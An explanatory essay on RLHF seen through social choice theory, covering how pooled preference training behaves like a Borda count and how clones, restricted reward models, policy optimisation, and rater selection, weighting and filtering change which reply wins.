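Siththaranjan and colleagues first checked the theorem in an artificial setting. Each option was a number a between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, the option was worth exactly a. From 0.8 upwards, a hidden coin flip made it worth either 2a or nothing, for an average of a. Someone maximising average value should therefore choose the option at a = 1. The Borda score instead climbs to about 0.9 just below a = 0.8, drops to 0.45 at 0.8 and recovers only to 0.55 at a = 1, because the risky options lose almost all their comparisons half of the time. The scores learned from comparisons closely followed the Borda curve.

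The other experiment used language models and a public dataset from Anthropic. In half of the dataset, raters chose the more helpful and honest reply, and in the other half they chose the less harmful one. The data given to the reward models did not include which instruction the raters had followed. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one reward model on each half and one on both. They then tested the models on pairs of replies to jailbreak prompts, which people design to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. One reply in each pair was safe and the other provided the harmful help.

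They also trained "distributional models", which give each reply a range of possible scores instead of a single number. A cautious version scores each reply near the bottom of its range, which penalises replies on which the two instructions conflict.

| Reward model | Comparisons used | Scored the harmful reply higher | Agreed with raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
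| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional (categorical) | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distributional (categorical), cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Pooling the helpfulness and harmlessness data produced a model that matched neither group of raters' instructions. It preferred the harmful reply for a quarter of the jailbreak prompts, compared with under 4% for a model trained on the harmlessness data alone. The distributional model did worse than the standard one until the researchers made it cautious. It was mainly useful for showing where the data conflicted. One measure of how much the visible text explained the variation in scores was 0.63 for the helpfulness data and 0.53 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.41 for the two combined.

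These results date from 2023, and little can be inferred about current chatbots from the jailbreak rates. The results are still good evidence that pooling conflicting standards can hide a conflict that the separate datasets would reveal. They are weaker evidence for the Borda rule itself than the artificial test, where the researchers could compare the learned scores directly with the Borda curve. For the chatbot data, the researchers inferred the Borda rule from the theorem.

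### Keeping only the majority label

*Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) proves that the rule changes from Borda to Copeland if the developer merges the raters' answers for each pair into one majority label before training.

The result follows from the Borda theorem. After the merging step, the share of votes for y over z is 1 if y has a majority and 0 if z has one. The Borda score of a reply is its average share, so it's now the fraction of other replies that it beats. If all pairs are equally frequent, ranking replies by that fraction is the same as ranking them by number of majority wins.

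B therefore comes first for the five raters. Because B never loses after merging, its best-fitting score is infinite unless something limits it. If the developer adds 0.05 times the sum of the squared scores to the combined loss for the three pairs, the scores settle at about 1.76 for B, 0 for A and −1.76 for C.

Merging the five raters' choices into a majority label makes the gap between B and A as large as the gap between A and C, even though three raters prefer B to A and all five prefer A to C. A's Borda lead came from its margin over C. The majority label discards that margin, which puts B ahead.

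Xiao and colleagues use the result to explain why RLHF works so well even though Borda can fail to select the reply that most raters rank first. They argue that developers rarely pay two people to judge the same pair, since that would double the cost. With one rater per pair, every recorded share is already 0 or 1, as it would be after merging. Xiao and colleagues prove that if the recorded labels contain a Condorcet winner, standard training gives it the highest score.

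The proof is sound, but it concerns the labels, and a single rater's label can easily differ from the majority preference of the group. Suppose the developer asks one of the five raters about each pair, choosing a rater at random each time. The label for A against B favours A with probability 0.4, and A is certain to beat C, so A comes out on top 40% of the time. B has to win two comparisons at 0.6 each, so it comes out on top only 36% of the time. In the remaining 24%, the labels form a cycle and all three replies tie. B is therefore less likely to win than A, even though most raters prefer B to each alternative.

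In the procedure Ouyang and colleagues described, a contractor ranked all the displayed replies at once. If only one contractor ranks the replies to a prompt, the labels for that prompt reproduce that person's ranking, and the Condorcet winner is that person's favourite. But across many similar prompts, the single labels begin to act as samples of what raters in general prefer, and a network that gives similar replies similar scores fits something much closer to the pooled shares. The explanation therefore shows that sparse labels avoid one kind of inconsistency, but not that training finds what most raters want. RLHF may also succeed for other reasons, such as raters agreeing on many questions.

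Xiao and colleagues call the good behaviour largely incidental, a by-product of cost. They recommend merging labels by majority if developers start to collect several per pair. Their account is based on OpenAI's published descriptions and treats one rater per pair as the normal case, whereas Halpern and colleagues regard majority labels as common practice. The aggregation rule for any particular model therefore depends on how its developers collected and merged labels, which outsiders may be unable to check.

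Both rules produce a ranking, but a language model can also divide its replies among several answers. Xiao and colleagues propose that when raters fall into groups with conflicting preferences, the model should give each group's preferred replies a probability proportional to the group's size. For the five raters, the model would give B 60% of the time and A 40%. Pooled training with β = 1 instead gives A 51% of the time, B 38%, and C 11%, even though nobody ranks C first. Xiao and colleagues prove that standard reward modelling can't guarantee the proportional result.

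### Designing the loss around a voting rule

*Differential Voting* changes the aggregation rule without merging or altering the comparisons. It replaces the logistic loss with one designed to imitate a particular voting rule. Here, Δ is the score gap between two replies, and v is +1 if the rater chose the first reply and −1 if the rater chose the second.

One of the proposed losses imitates the Kemeny rule, which picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest individual votes. Of the 15 votes in the five-rater example, the order B, A, C contradicts four and the order A, B, C contradicts five. The Kemeny rule therefore puts B first. The loss for one comparison is

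σ( −v · Δ / τ )

As the smoothing constant τ shrinks towards zero, this loss approaches 1 when the scores contradict the rater's choice and 0 when they agree with it. Minimising the total then means minimising the number of contradicted votes. Each contradicted vote adds at most 1 to the total, however large the gap between the scores, while the ordinary logistic loss keeps growing as that gap widens.

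The other loss is meant to imitate the Copeland rule:

−v · tanh( k · ( σ(Δ/τ) − ½ ) ) + (λ/2) · Δ²

The tanh function levels off at −1 and +1, so a wide gap lowers the loss only slightly more than a clear one, and the last term keeps the scores finite. The support for calling this a Copeland loss is limited. *Differential Voting* proves that the loss matches the majority's preference for each pair considered alone. But when k is very large, each comparison contributes −1 to the loss if the scores agree with the rater and +1 if they don't, apart from the small penalty on gaps. Summing over all comparisons again counts contradicted votes, which suggests the Kemeny rule. The two rules pick the same reply whenever there is a Condorcet winner, so a test on such cases can't distinguish them.

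The experiments used simulated votes over five, seven or nine alternatives and involved no language model. Each alternative had its own free score, so that any difference in the results would come from the loss. Some sets of preferences had a clear order, some had near-ties and some had majority cycles. The standard logistic loss often missed the Copeland winner when there were cycles or near-ties. The Copeland-style loss found that winner when a stable majority existed but was erratic when the alternatives were nearly tied. The Kemeny-style loss consistently came closer than the logistic loss to the ranking that contradicts the fewest votes.

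Another test mixed several groups with different preferences and hid which group each vote came from. As group sizes changed, the logistic loss often failed to select the Condorcet winner, as expected from the Borda theorem. The Kemeny-style loss always selected it, and the Copeland-style loss did so when the majority was stable.

The logistic loss also ended up far from the Kemeny ranking when the preferences had a clear order, which is hard to reconcile with the theory. If the chance of preferring one alternative to another depends only on the difference in their value, then Borda, Copeland and Kemeny all rank the alternatives by value. The logistic loss should produce the same ranking if every pair is equally frequent and there are enough votes. Part of the measured gap may therefore come from how the experiment sampled the votes or fitted the scores. The result for hidden groups is better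 supported, because a direct calculation with the five raters shows that pooled logistic training can rank a Condorcet winner second.

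## Why one pipeline can answer to several rules

The Borda theorem is about the scores that an ideal reward model gives to a fixed list of replies. Users, however, see what a language model writes after an imperfect reward model has steered it. Several steps in a real pipeline can change which reply ranks first even if no rater changes their mind.

### The list of candidates

Three of the five raters in the running example rank the replies B, A, C, and two rank them A, C, B. A has the higher Borda score when all three replies are candidates, and B has the higher one without C. C doesn't have to disappear for this to happen. It only has to become rare, because the Borda score averages over the replies that the developer draws. If c is the chance of drawing C, then

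Borda(A) − Borda(B) = 0.4 · c − 0.1 · (1 − c) = 0.5 · c − 0.1

A does 40 percentage points better than B against C (100% compared with 60%) and 10 points worse against the other opponents. A therefore comes first if C makes up more than a fifth of the draws, and B comes first if C makes up less. That share depends on the model that writes the candidates, not on the raters.

Merging the answers into majority labels removes the problem here, since B beats both opponents however often they appear. It doesn't help when the majorities form a cycle. If X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, all three tie under the Copeland rule, but adding a copy of Y gives X a second win and first place.

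Copies are common in this setting because, as Halpern and colleagues explain, a language model tends to produce a few substantive answers in many wordings. The number of versions of an answer therefore reflects the model more than what people want. Suppose the developer adds three paraphrases of A to the list, and the raters treat each one exactly like A. The copies hurt A by reducing the share of C, the opponent A did best against, from a third to a sixth, and B overtakes A.

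Voting theorists call a rule independent of clones if adding duplicates of a candidate doesn't change the result. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, adapt this condition to reward models. They require that adding a reply very close to an existing one barely changes any score, and that the two replies get almost the same score. They prove that standard Bradley-Terry training doesn't meet this condition.

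To fix this, Procaccia and colleagues weight each reply by how much of the space of possible replies lies closer to it than to any other candidate. In their example, three replies at three corners of a square get weights of 37.5%, 25% and 37.5%. If a near-copy of one of the 37.5% replies is added, that pair gets 42% in total, and the other two replies get 34% and 24%. The closer the copy is to the original, the less the other weights change. They prove that training with these weights passes their test, provided that raters value similar replies similarly.

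In the running example, the four versions of A would share roughly one reply's weight, so the paraphrases would no longer decide the winner. But the weighted method is still a form of Borda count, because it ranks replies by their average win rate against a set of opponents, which the developer now weights deliberately instead of leaving to accident. If C occupied less than a fifth of the space, B would win. Halpern and colleagues note that the guarantee depends on how the developer represents replies as points and measures the distance between them.

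Procaccia and colleagues also ran a small test with the prompt "Describe Paris". A language model wrote the descriptions and played three types of rater, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Standard training gave descriptions about romance the highest average score. After the researchers added near-copies, descriptions about art scored highest. The weighted method gave about the same averages both times. The test shows that near-copies can change a learned reward, but it does not measure how often they do so in real data. The researchers expect ordinary answers to this prompt to be less sharply divided by topic.

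### When everyone agrees and the reward model doesn't

The Borda theorem also assumes that the developer can set each reply's score freely. A real reward model computes scores from features of the text, and it can violate even unanimity by ranking a reply below one that every rater considers worse. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies the simplest version, in which the score is a weighted sum of fixed features and training adjusts only the weights. The paper assumes that each rater's preferences follow a weighted sum of the same features, so the features cover everything the raters care about.

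A small case shows how this can go wrong. Suppose the reward model has two features, length in words and a clarity mark out of 100. Three of five raters like long replies and two like short ones. All five also give a little credit for clarity, enough to decide between replies of the same length. Every rater compares every pair of these four replies:

| Reply | Words | Clarity | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
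| P | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| Q | 200 | 50 | 0.21 |
| R | 600 | 90 | 0.49 |
| S | 100 | 51 | −0.01 |

The majority's ranking, from best to worst, is R, Q, S, P, and the minority's is S, P, Q, R. All five raters prefer S to P, yet the best-fitting reward model scores S slightly lower than P.

The reason is that 60% of raters prefer the longer reply whether it is 100 or 500 words longer, while a score that rises steadily with length would predict a bigger majority for the bigger gap. R is both the longest and the clearest reply, so the model can correct its overestimate for R by giving clarity a negative weight. The unanimous vote for S pushes that weight up only weakly, because S and P differ by a single mark.

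The error is tiny for S, but it grows when the model scores replies that nobody compared. A new 100-word reply with a clarity mark of 90 would score about 0.57 below P, so the model would predict that 64% of raters prefer P, when none would.

Ge and colleagues prove that minimising any of a wide class of loss functions, including the logistic loss, can violate unanimity. Their proof uses six replies in three nearly identical pairs. Training on majority labels doesn't prevent this, because in this setting every rule that uses only the majority's choice in each pair can violate unanimity. They also construct a rule that respects unanimity, a version of Copeland with unanimity as a constraint, but it doesn't work by minimising an ordinary loss.

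Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, show that the failure persists with more flexible reward models. Their results cover polynomials of any fixed degree, and neural networks with limits on the size of their weights and one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two. Three raters are enough to produce the failure in each case, but the counterexample gets larger as the model does. For polynomials of degree d it needs d(d + 1) + 2 replies, which is 8 for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that the result extends to deep networks and transformers, the type of network behind language models. Neither proof shows how often a large reward model contradicts its raters when they all agree.

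Hollender and Kraiczy also find conditions under which ordinary training does satisfy unanimity, even for pairs that nobody compared. The reward must be a weighted sum of features, the comparisons must cover every direction of difference between replies equally, and the differences must all be the same size. If the sizes vary, unanimity can fail.

In the four-reply case, rescaling every difference to the same size would make the comparison between S and P count as much as the others, and clarity would get a positive weight. A developer can therefore restore unanimity by changing the data, without changing the loss function. Agreement with the majority is harder to ensure, since Hollender and Kraiczy prove that it can fail even under their ideal conditions.

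### What users see

The policy step, which turns scores into a trained language model, multiplies each reply's starting probability by a factor that rises with its score. The most common reply after training is therefore the one with the highest value of

r(y) + β · log π₀(y)

where β is again the weight on staying close to the starting model π₀. The second term gives familiar replies a head start that has nothing to do with the raters.

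A's fitted score is about 0.31 higher than B's. The table shows how often the trained model would give A when it gives either A or B.

| Starting ratio of A to B | β = 1 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 58% | 82% | 99.8% |
| 1 to 2 | 40% | 70% | 99.6% |
| 1 to 9 | 13% | 34% | 98% |

The raters and the reward model are the same in all nine cells. Training raises A's probability relative to B's in every cell, but users still see B more often in the two lower rows at β = 1 and in the bottom row at β = 0.2.

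*Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) says that the starting model and the reward together determine the best policy. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that, in the extreme case, a reply with zero probability under the starting model stays at zero, however much raters would have liked it.

The starting model can also affect the scores, because developers often use it to write the candidates. Suppose it produces A 30% of the time, B 60% and C 10%. C's share of the draws is below a fifth, so B has both the highest score and the highest starting probability.

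The strength of optimisation also determines whether the result is a single winner or a mixture. As β approaches zero, the model gives only the top-scoring reply. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) describes this as following the majority opinion and ignoring every minority. In the five-rater example, the result does not even follow a majority, since the top-scoring reply, A, is the favourite of only two raters. The paper proposes a different penalty, which makes the model give each reply as often as the scores imply that people would choose it. In the example, that means 51% for A, 38% for B and 11% for C.

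### A rater drawn at random

Wojtowicz and colleagues compare pooled training with a procedure that follows one rater at a time. Each time the model has to choose between two options, the procedure draws one of the raters who judged that choice and does what that rater says. They prove that, on average, pooled training and this procedure have the same effect on each person's welfare.

The proof uses the same condition for a minimum as the Borda theorem. Let z be a choice between two options, q(z) how often it comes up, d(z) the difference between the options' features, and p(z) the share of raters who pick the first option. If θ stands for the fitted weights on the features, the loss is at its minimum when

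Σ q(z) · [ σ( θ · d(z) ) − p(z) ] · d(z) = 0

The bracket is the fitted model's chance of picking the first option minus the random rater's chance. Wojtowicz and colleagues assume that each person's welfare is also a weighted sum of the features, so a person with weights w gains w · d(z) when the first option replaces the second. Multiplying the equation by w shows that the differences in that person's welfare cancel out over all the choices.

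The five raters fit this framework if each reply counts as its own feature. For example, a rater might value B at 10, A at 4 and C at 0, with the three possible choices coming up equally often.

| Choice | Random rater picks the first | Fitted model picks the first | Value to this rater, random rater | Value to this rater, fitted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 40% | 58% | 7.6 | 6.5 |
| B or C | 60% | 78% | 6.0 | 7.8 |
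| A or C | 100% | 82% | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| Average | | | 5.9 | 5.9 |

The averages match because both procedures pick each reply equally often overall. Under either one, A's pick rates across the pairs add up to 140 percentage points, B's to 120 and C's to 40. But the procedures differ on individual pairs. The fitted model picks A over B about 58% of the time, although 60% of the raters would pick B. This rater loses out when the choice is between A and B, and makes up the loss when C is an option.

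The result therefore depends on users facing the same mix of choices as the raters did. If C hardly ever came up after training, the B supporter would be worse off than with a random rater. The theorem also leaves out the starting model. The fitted model in the table behaves like a policy with β = 1 that started out giving both options equally often, and a more strongly optimised policy would no longer match it.

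This helps to explain two apparent contradictions. Wojtowicz and colleagues find that raters who answer without noise cannot gain by lying, yet two of the B supporters could make B the Borda winner by falsely ranking C above A. Both can be true because whether a rater gains by lying depends on what the developer does after fitting the scores. On average, the lie doesn't make the fitted model pick B more often and only replaces some picks of A with picks of C, which lowers the average value to the rater in the table from 5.9 to 5.3. But if the developer optimises so strongly that users see only the top-scoring reply, the same lie replaces A, worth 4 to that rater, with B, worth 10.

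The other apparent contradiction concerns unanimity. Wojtowicz and colleagues call a procedure unanimous if it gives people what they want when they all have identical preferences. Ge and colleagues also require it to respect agreement about a single pair when people disagree about the rest. Pooled training can meet the weaker condition but fail the stronger one. In the four-reply case, a random rater would always choose S over P, but the fitted model would do so slightly less than half the time.

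### How training differs from an election

Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, trace such difficulties to differences between elections and RLHF. In a textbook election, voters rank a short, fixed list of candidates, and the rule picks a winner from that list. In RLHF, different raters see different small samples of an endless supply of possible replies, and the raters may not represent the wider population. RLHF then produces a function that has to score replies nobody has seen.

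Even the meaning of "candidate" is open. Dai and Fleisig treat a prompt together with its reply as the candidate, because a reward model has to score any such pair. Procaccia and colleagues add that it could be the reply alone, or the language model that wrote it. A rule can respect the raters' preferences among whole models without respecting their preferences among individual replies.

Dai and Fleisig separate the problem of combining the judgments of people who disagree from the problem of extending those judgments to new replies. Training solves both together, but in their view RLHF research has concentrated almost entirely on the second. They restate several voting conditions to cover unseen replies and unseen people. Unanimity carries over fairly directly, but the requirement that a majority's first choice win does not, because training does not choose a single winner.

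Dai and Fleisig's translation of the Condorcet condition compares the average strength of people's preferences for two replies, whereas the original counts how many people prefer each one. A few people with strong preferences could outweigh a majority with mild ones, which the original rules out. Dai and Fleisig also consider lying less of a concern when there are very many alternatives and the output is a set of scores. The five-rater example suggests that this depends on how strongly the developer then optimises for the top score.

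### Which premises survive

Whether A or B wins depends on more than the training objective, which is where An and Du place the collective decision rule. With the same loss and the same five raters, the winner also depends on how often C appears, which features the reward model uses, what the starting model tends to write, and the size of β.

A defender of the named-rule claim could reply that elections work the same way. Adding a candidate can change the winner of a Borda count, but the rule is still Borda, and the list of candidates is one of its inputs. This is a good answer to the problem of clones, but it doesn't cover restricted reward models or the policy step. A restricted reward model can place P above S even when all five raters prefer S, which no Borda count over the four replies could do. In the policy step, B can remain the most common reply although A has the higher score.

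Premise 2, that the procedure settles conflicts and so acts as an aggregation rule, still holds if "the procedure" means the whole pipeline with all its settings fixed. The claim that the rule is Borda holds only for the scores, and only under the theorem's conditions. The random-rater result is about average welfare and holds under different conditions, so both can be true of the same pipeline, but neither predicts what a user will see.

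Premise 3, that other procedures would settle the same judgments differently, becomes stronger because a developer can reverse the order of A and B without changing the raters' answers or the loss function. Under premise 4, such a difference favours some people and needs a justification. Three paraphrases of A are enough to favour three raters over the other two, and the developer can't justify that by pointing to the raters' answers, which haven't changed. Other settings are easier to defend. A large β favours whatever the starting model already wrote, but it also keeps the model away from text that the reward model can't score reliably.

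According to Premise 5, dropping the social choice framing removes scrutiny. If so, the scrutiny has to cover more than the name of a voting rule, because an outsider who knows only that a developer pools comparisons and fits a Bradley-Terry model cannot tell which of two disputed replies users will get.

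## How choosing, filtering and weighting raters changes the result

Before computing any loss, a developer chooses whom to hire as raters, what to tell them, whose work to keep, which disputed items to discard, and how much weight to give each person or dataset. Any of these choices can change which reply ranks first, even if the candidate replies and loss function stay the same.

In the running example, let s be the share of votes from raters who rank the replies B, A, C rather than A, C, B. If the developer reduces each pair to a majority label, B wins when s is above one half. If the developer pools the comparisons, B gets an average of 2s Borda points and A gets 2(1 − s) + s = 2 − s, so B wins only when s is above two thirds.

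| Share of votes from B-first raters | Winner with majority labels | Winner with pooled training |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/2 | A | A |
| Between 1/2 and 2/3 | B | A |
| Above 2/3 | B | B |

With five equal raters, s is 60%, so the example falls in the middle row. If a quality check removes two of the three B-first raters, s drops to a third, and A wins even with majority labels. If the developer instead keeps everyone, pools the comparisons and multiplies each B-first rater's votes by w, the B-first share becomes 3w / (2 + 3w). B wins when w is greater than 4/3, because that share is then above two thirds. Hiring two more B-first raters instead of weighting the votes would also make B win.

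### Hiring and instructing raters

OpenAI found contractors for InstructGPT through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. Ouyang and colleagues report that candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked model replies, and that the researchers measured how often these answers matched their own. Candidates also wrote replies to sensitive prompts and listed the cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. The researchers then chose among the candidates subjectively, with a soft cutoff of 75% agreement.

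A test like this can settle a dispute before training begins. If the researchers rank the replies A, C, B, a B-first rater agrees with them on only one of the three pairs, A against C. The other common check is how often raters agree with each other. Here, a B-first rater agrees with the other four raters 67% of the time on average and an A-first rater only 50%, so a cutoff of 60% would instead remove the A-first raters and leave only the three B-first raters.

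Some evidence suggests that OpenAI's screening made little difference. Ouyang and colleagues also hired raters who had not taken the screening test and who supplied no training data. These raters preferred InstructGPT to its predecessor GPT-3 about as strongly as the screened raters did, and agreed with each other slightly more often (77% against 73%). In another test, reward models predicted the choices of raters whose data they were trained on 72.4% of the time, and those of other raters 69.6% of the time. But raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 85% of the time. People with quite different values could agree on that comparison, so it is weak evidence about whether screening matters for replies that divide people.

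Guidelines can change how raters vote. While collecting training data, OpenAI told raters to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness, but for the final evaluations it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. It also told raters to reward humility about uncertain facts, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect this is partly why InstructGPT hedged too much on simple questions.

"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" openly states that the model followed the preferences of the contractors, the researchers who wrote the instructions, and the customers who supplied most of the prompts. It doesn't claim that any of these groups was the right source of preferences. Of the 19 contractors who answered a survey, about half identified as Southeast Asian and about three quarters were under 35.

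Anthropic, by contrast, largely let raters decide for themselves what counted as helpful or harmful, and did not remove people for disagreeing (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). It later found that its raters agreed with its researchers only about 63% of the time. If the two companies' measures are comparable, the average Anthropic rater would have fallen below OpenAI's cutoff.

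To select its raters, Anthropic recruited US-based workers with a "master" qualification on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, along with others from Upwork, and spot-checked their writing. Bai and colleagues conjectured that people who wrote well and had interesting conversations with the model would also judge its replies well. Testing raters' writing may favour educated people, whose preferences could differ from other people's, even though it doesn't directly penalise unpopular opinions.

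### How some raters come to count more

The pooled loss counts every comparison equally, so a rater who supplies ten times as many comparisons as another has about ten times the weight, even though nobody assigned any weights. Suppose one of the three B-first raters works ten times as fast as each of the other four. That rater then supplies 10 of every 14 comparisons, the B-first share rises to 86%, and B wins under pooled training.

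The effect is only approximately tenfold because it depends on what each person rates. Someone who rates only cooking prompts has little influence on replies about politics. OpenAI's recipe weights all prompts equally, so a rater's influence depends on the number of prompts they rate rather than the number of comparisons. Wojtowicz and colleagues include the effect in their theory by describing the training data as a distribution over rater-question pairs. When pooled training matches a randomly drawn rater, a prolific rater is therefore more likely to be drawn.

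In practice, some raters can have far more weight than others. Bai and colleagues report that roughly 20 people supplied about 80% of their data. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) counts 115 raters in Anthropic's public dataset. If both figures describe the same data, the average prolific rater had about 19 times the weight of the average remaining rater. The dataset doesn't record who made each comparison, so outsiders can't correct for this.

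Developers can limit how many prompts come from each customer. Ouyang and colleagues used at most 200 from any one account, which stopped heavy users from dominating the dataset.

Whole datasets acquire weights in the same way. Anthropic's first batch had 44,000 comparisons about helpfulness and 42,000 about harm. Two later batches brought the totals to 118,000 for helpfulness and 44,000 for harm. Unless the developer corrects for this, helpfulness counts more than two and a half times as much as harmlessness.

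Filtering by strength of preference can also affect whose judgments count. Anthropic's raters could say how strongly they preferred a reply, but Bai and colleagues dropped every comparison with the weakest available preference and weighted the rest equally, so a moderate preference counted as much as a strong one.

### What developers disclose and what they discard

In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) complained that developers had published very little about their reward models. They held that an organisation using RLHF has to answer whose preferences it includes and how it weighs them. Two large open datasets from 2025 provide some of this information.

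Meta's Community Alignment dataset contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Zhang and colleagues report that a data-labelling platform hired the raters at $28 to $90 an hour, depending on country and education. Every rater went through training, and the project used attention tests and human checks of the raters' written explanations. The median rater made 67 comparisons. The dataset keeps each rater's choices separate, so other developers can reweight them. A subset of 2,215 raters is already balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. At least ten people answered each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how opinion divides on a single question.

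NVIDIA discloses more about filtering in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which describes more than 40,000 items rated by over 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions. Scale AI supplied the raters for general, science and coding tasks, and the company Translated supplied those for other languages. Science raters needed a relevant degree, and coding raters needed software engineering experience. General tasks make up 46% of the dataset, coding 22%, other languages 20% and science 12%.

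Scale AI's raters tended to call one reply clearly better, while Translated's more often called it only slightly better. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its raters to be more decisive, or that the multilingual prompts may have been easier and led to replies that differed less.

Three to five people rated each item from −3 (the first reply is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), with no option for a tie. NVIDIA dropped any item if a rater said neither reply was valid. For each remaining item, it kept the three ratings closest to each other, and dropped the item if they differed by more than 2. It then averaged the three ratings, rounded the result to a whole number, and excluded items that rounded to 0 from reward-model training.

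If the difference means the gap between the highest and lowest rating, the reward model is never trained on an item on which the three remaining raters split two to one. Opposing ratings are at most 2 apart only if they are −1 and +1. A two-to-one split between those ratings averages 1/3 or −1/3, which rounds to 0.

Filtering can turn a three-to-two split among five raters into a unanimous result. Suppose three people think B is slightly better than A (+1) and two think A is much better (−3). NVIDIA's procedure would keep the three mild ratings because they are identical and discard the two strong ones, so B would win. The average of all five ratings would be −0.6, in A's favour.

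After filtering, a standard measure of agreement between raters was 0.89, where 1 means perfect agreement. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to the filtering, so the figure doesn't measure how much people agreed beforehand.

Discarding disputed items isn't neutral either. In the running example, all five raters agree only on A against C. If the developer keeps only that pair, B appears in no comparison. With a small penalty on large scores, A ends up above zero, B at zero and C below zero. A comes first because raters disagree about B. In a real network, B's score would come from the starting weights and from comparisons of other replies.

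### Experiments on raters and disagreement

*Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests what choosing a single winning reply leaves out. Twenty Malaysians judged replies to prompts on subjects such as religion, language and workplace politics. Three people judged the three replies to each prompt and could accept as many as they liked. For 85 of the 107 prompts (79.4%), at least two replies were acceptable to a majority. For 44 prompts, no single reply had the most support.

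Choosing one winner per prompt also changed which replies looked popular. The reply listed third won only 14 prompts, but a majority of participants accepted it on 73. The reply listed first won 57 prompts and the one listed second won 36, although participants accepted the second slightly more often overall. There were many ties, so the tie-breaking rule may explain part of the first reply's lead.

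The figure of 79.4% is close to what chance would produce. Participants accepted 65% of the replies they judged, and if they had accepted replies at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more majority-accepted replies. Chua and colleagues checked for indiscriminate acceptance and found that people who accepted more replies didn't choose less popular ones (a correlation of −0.09), but random acceptance would also produce no correlation. The participants' written reasons are better evidence that they had thought about their answers. Chua and colleagues trained no model, so their study can show what a forced choice hides but not how much this changes a chatbot.

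Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained models in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany and collected 27,375 ratings of 1,761 prompt-and-reply pairs, mostly about gender. About three people rated each pair on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness, and they gave different ratings about 85% of the time.

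In one experiment, researchers used direct preference optimisation to train seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on ratings from different groups of people, using equal amounts of data from the groups they compared. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than those trained on men's. For emotional awareness, models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on White participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black participants'. All three differences were statistically significant. However, people within each group disagreed a great deal, so balancing the groups would not capture most of the disagreement.

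Another experiment kept the pool of raters and varied how the researchers handled disagreement about toxicity.

| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity score from the untrained model |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| Average rating for each item | −0.229 |
| Majority rating | −0.158 |
| First rater's rating only | −0.146 |
| Only items with complete agreement | −0.039 |

The difference between keeping every rating and taking a majority vote was 0.084, more than twice the difference between women's and men's ratings. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information and that majority voting suppresses minority views.

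Requiring complete agreement would leave only about 260 of the 1,761 items, so models trained on those items may have changed less because they had less to learn from. Comparing averaged ratings with the first rater's ratings is fairer, since both provide one label per item, and averaging still did much better. But averaging would also help if the disagreements were careless mistakes, because these partly cancel out. The experiment shows that the handling of disagreement changes a trained model, but not that respecting dissent caused the improvement. It also measured toxicity with another language model, GPT-4o-mini, and a less toxic model doesn't necessarily represent its raters better.

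Other evidence suggests the choice of raters sometimes matters little. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) reports on 550 raters who chose between actions in everyday scenarios, with ten people per scenario. Raters in all the recorded demographic groups chose actions showing a given trait at similar rates. But most raters lived in the United States or the United Kingdom, and groups with the same average can still disagree about particular scenarios.

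In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) found that existing reward models poorly matched several demographic groups' opinions on controversial topics, and that prompting the models to take a group's perspective did not fix this. Elle did not vary who supplied the training data, so the mismatch could also come from the language models the reward models were built on.

Diverse raters also need replies that differ in ways they care about. In a survey of 15,000 people in five countries, Zhang and colleagues found that people varied widely in whether they preferred replies with traditional or secular values, and replies that emphasized security or self-expression. Yet when the researchers drew sets of four replies from a language model in the usual way, 60% to 80% of the sets contained no reply with traditional values or none that emphasized security.

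They then trained models towards each of these values, using an AI judge in place of raters. With ordinary candidate replies, the trained models beat the originals at expressing the chosen value barely more often than chance. When the researchers instead asked a single model to write four replies with diverse values, the trained models won about 70% to 90% of the time. Recruiting raters with different values therefore achieves little if the replies they choose between don't reflect those differences.

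### Telling carelessness from dissent

Filtering can remove honest differences of opinion as well as careless work. Wang and colleagues give two reasons for excluding items with large disagreements: raters may have missed something important, or the task may have been "overly subjective". The second reason can apply to items on which careful raters disagree. Removing careless work is easier to defend, because some raters do click at random and a developer has no duty to count their clicks as votes. Filtering is also easiest to defend when an item has a correct answer, as many coding and science questions do.

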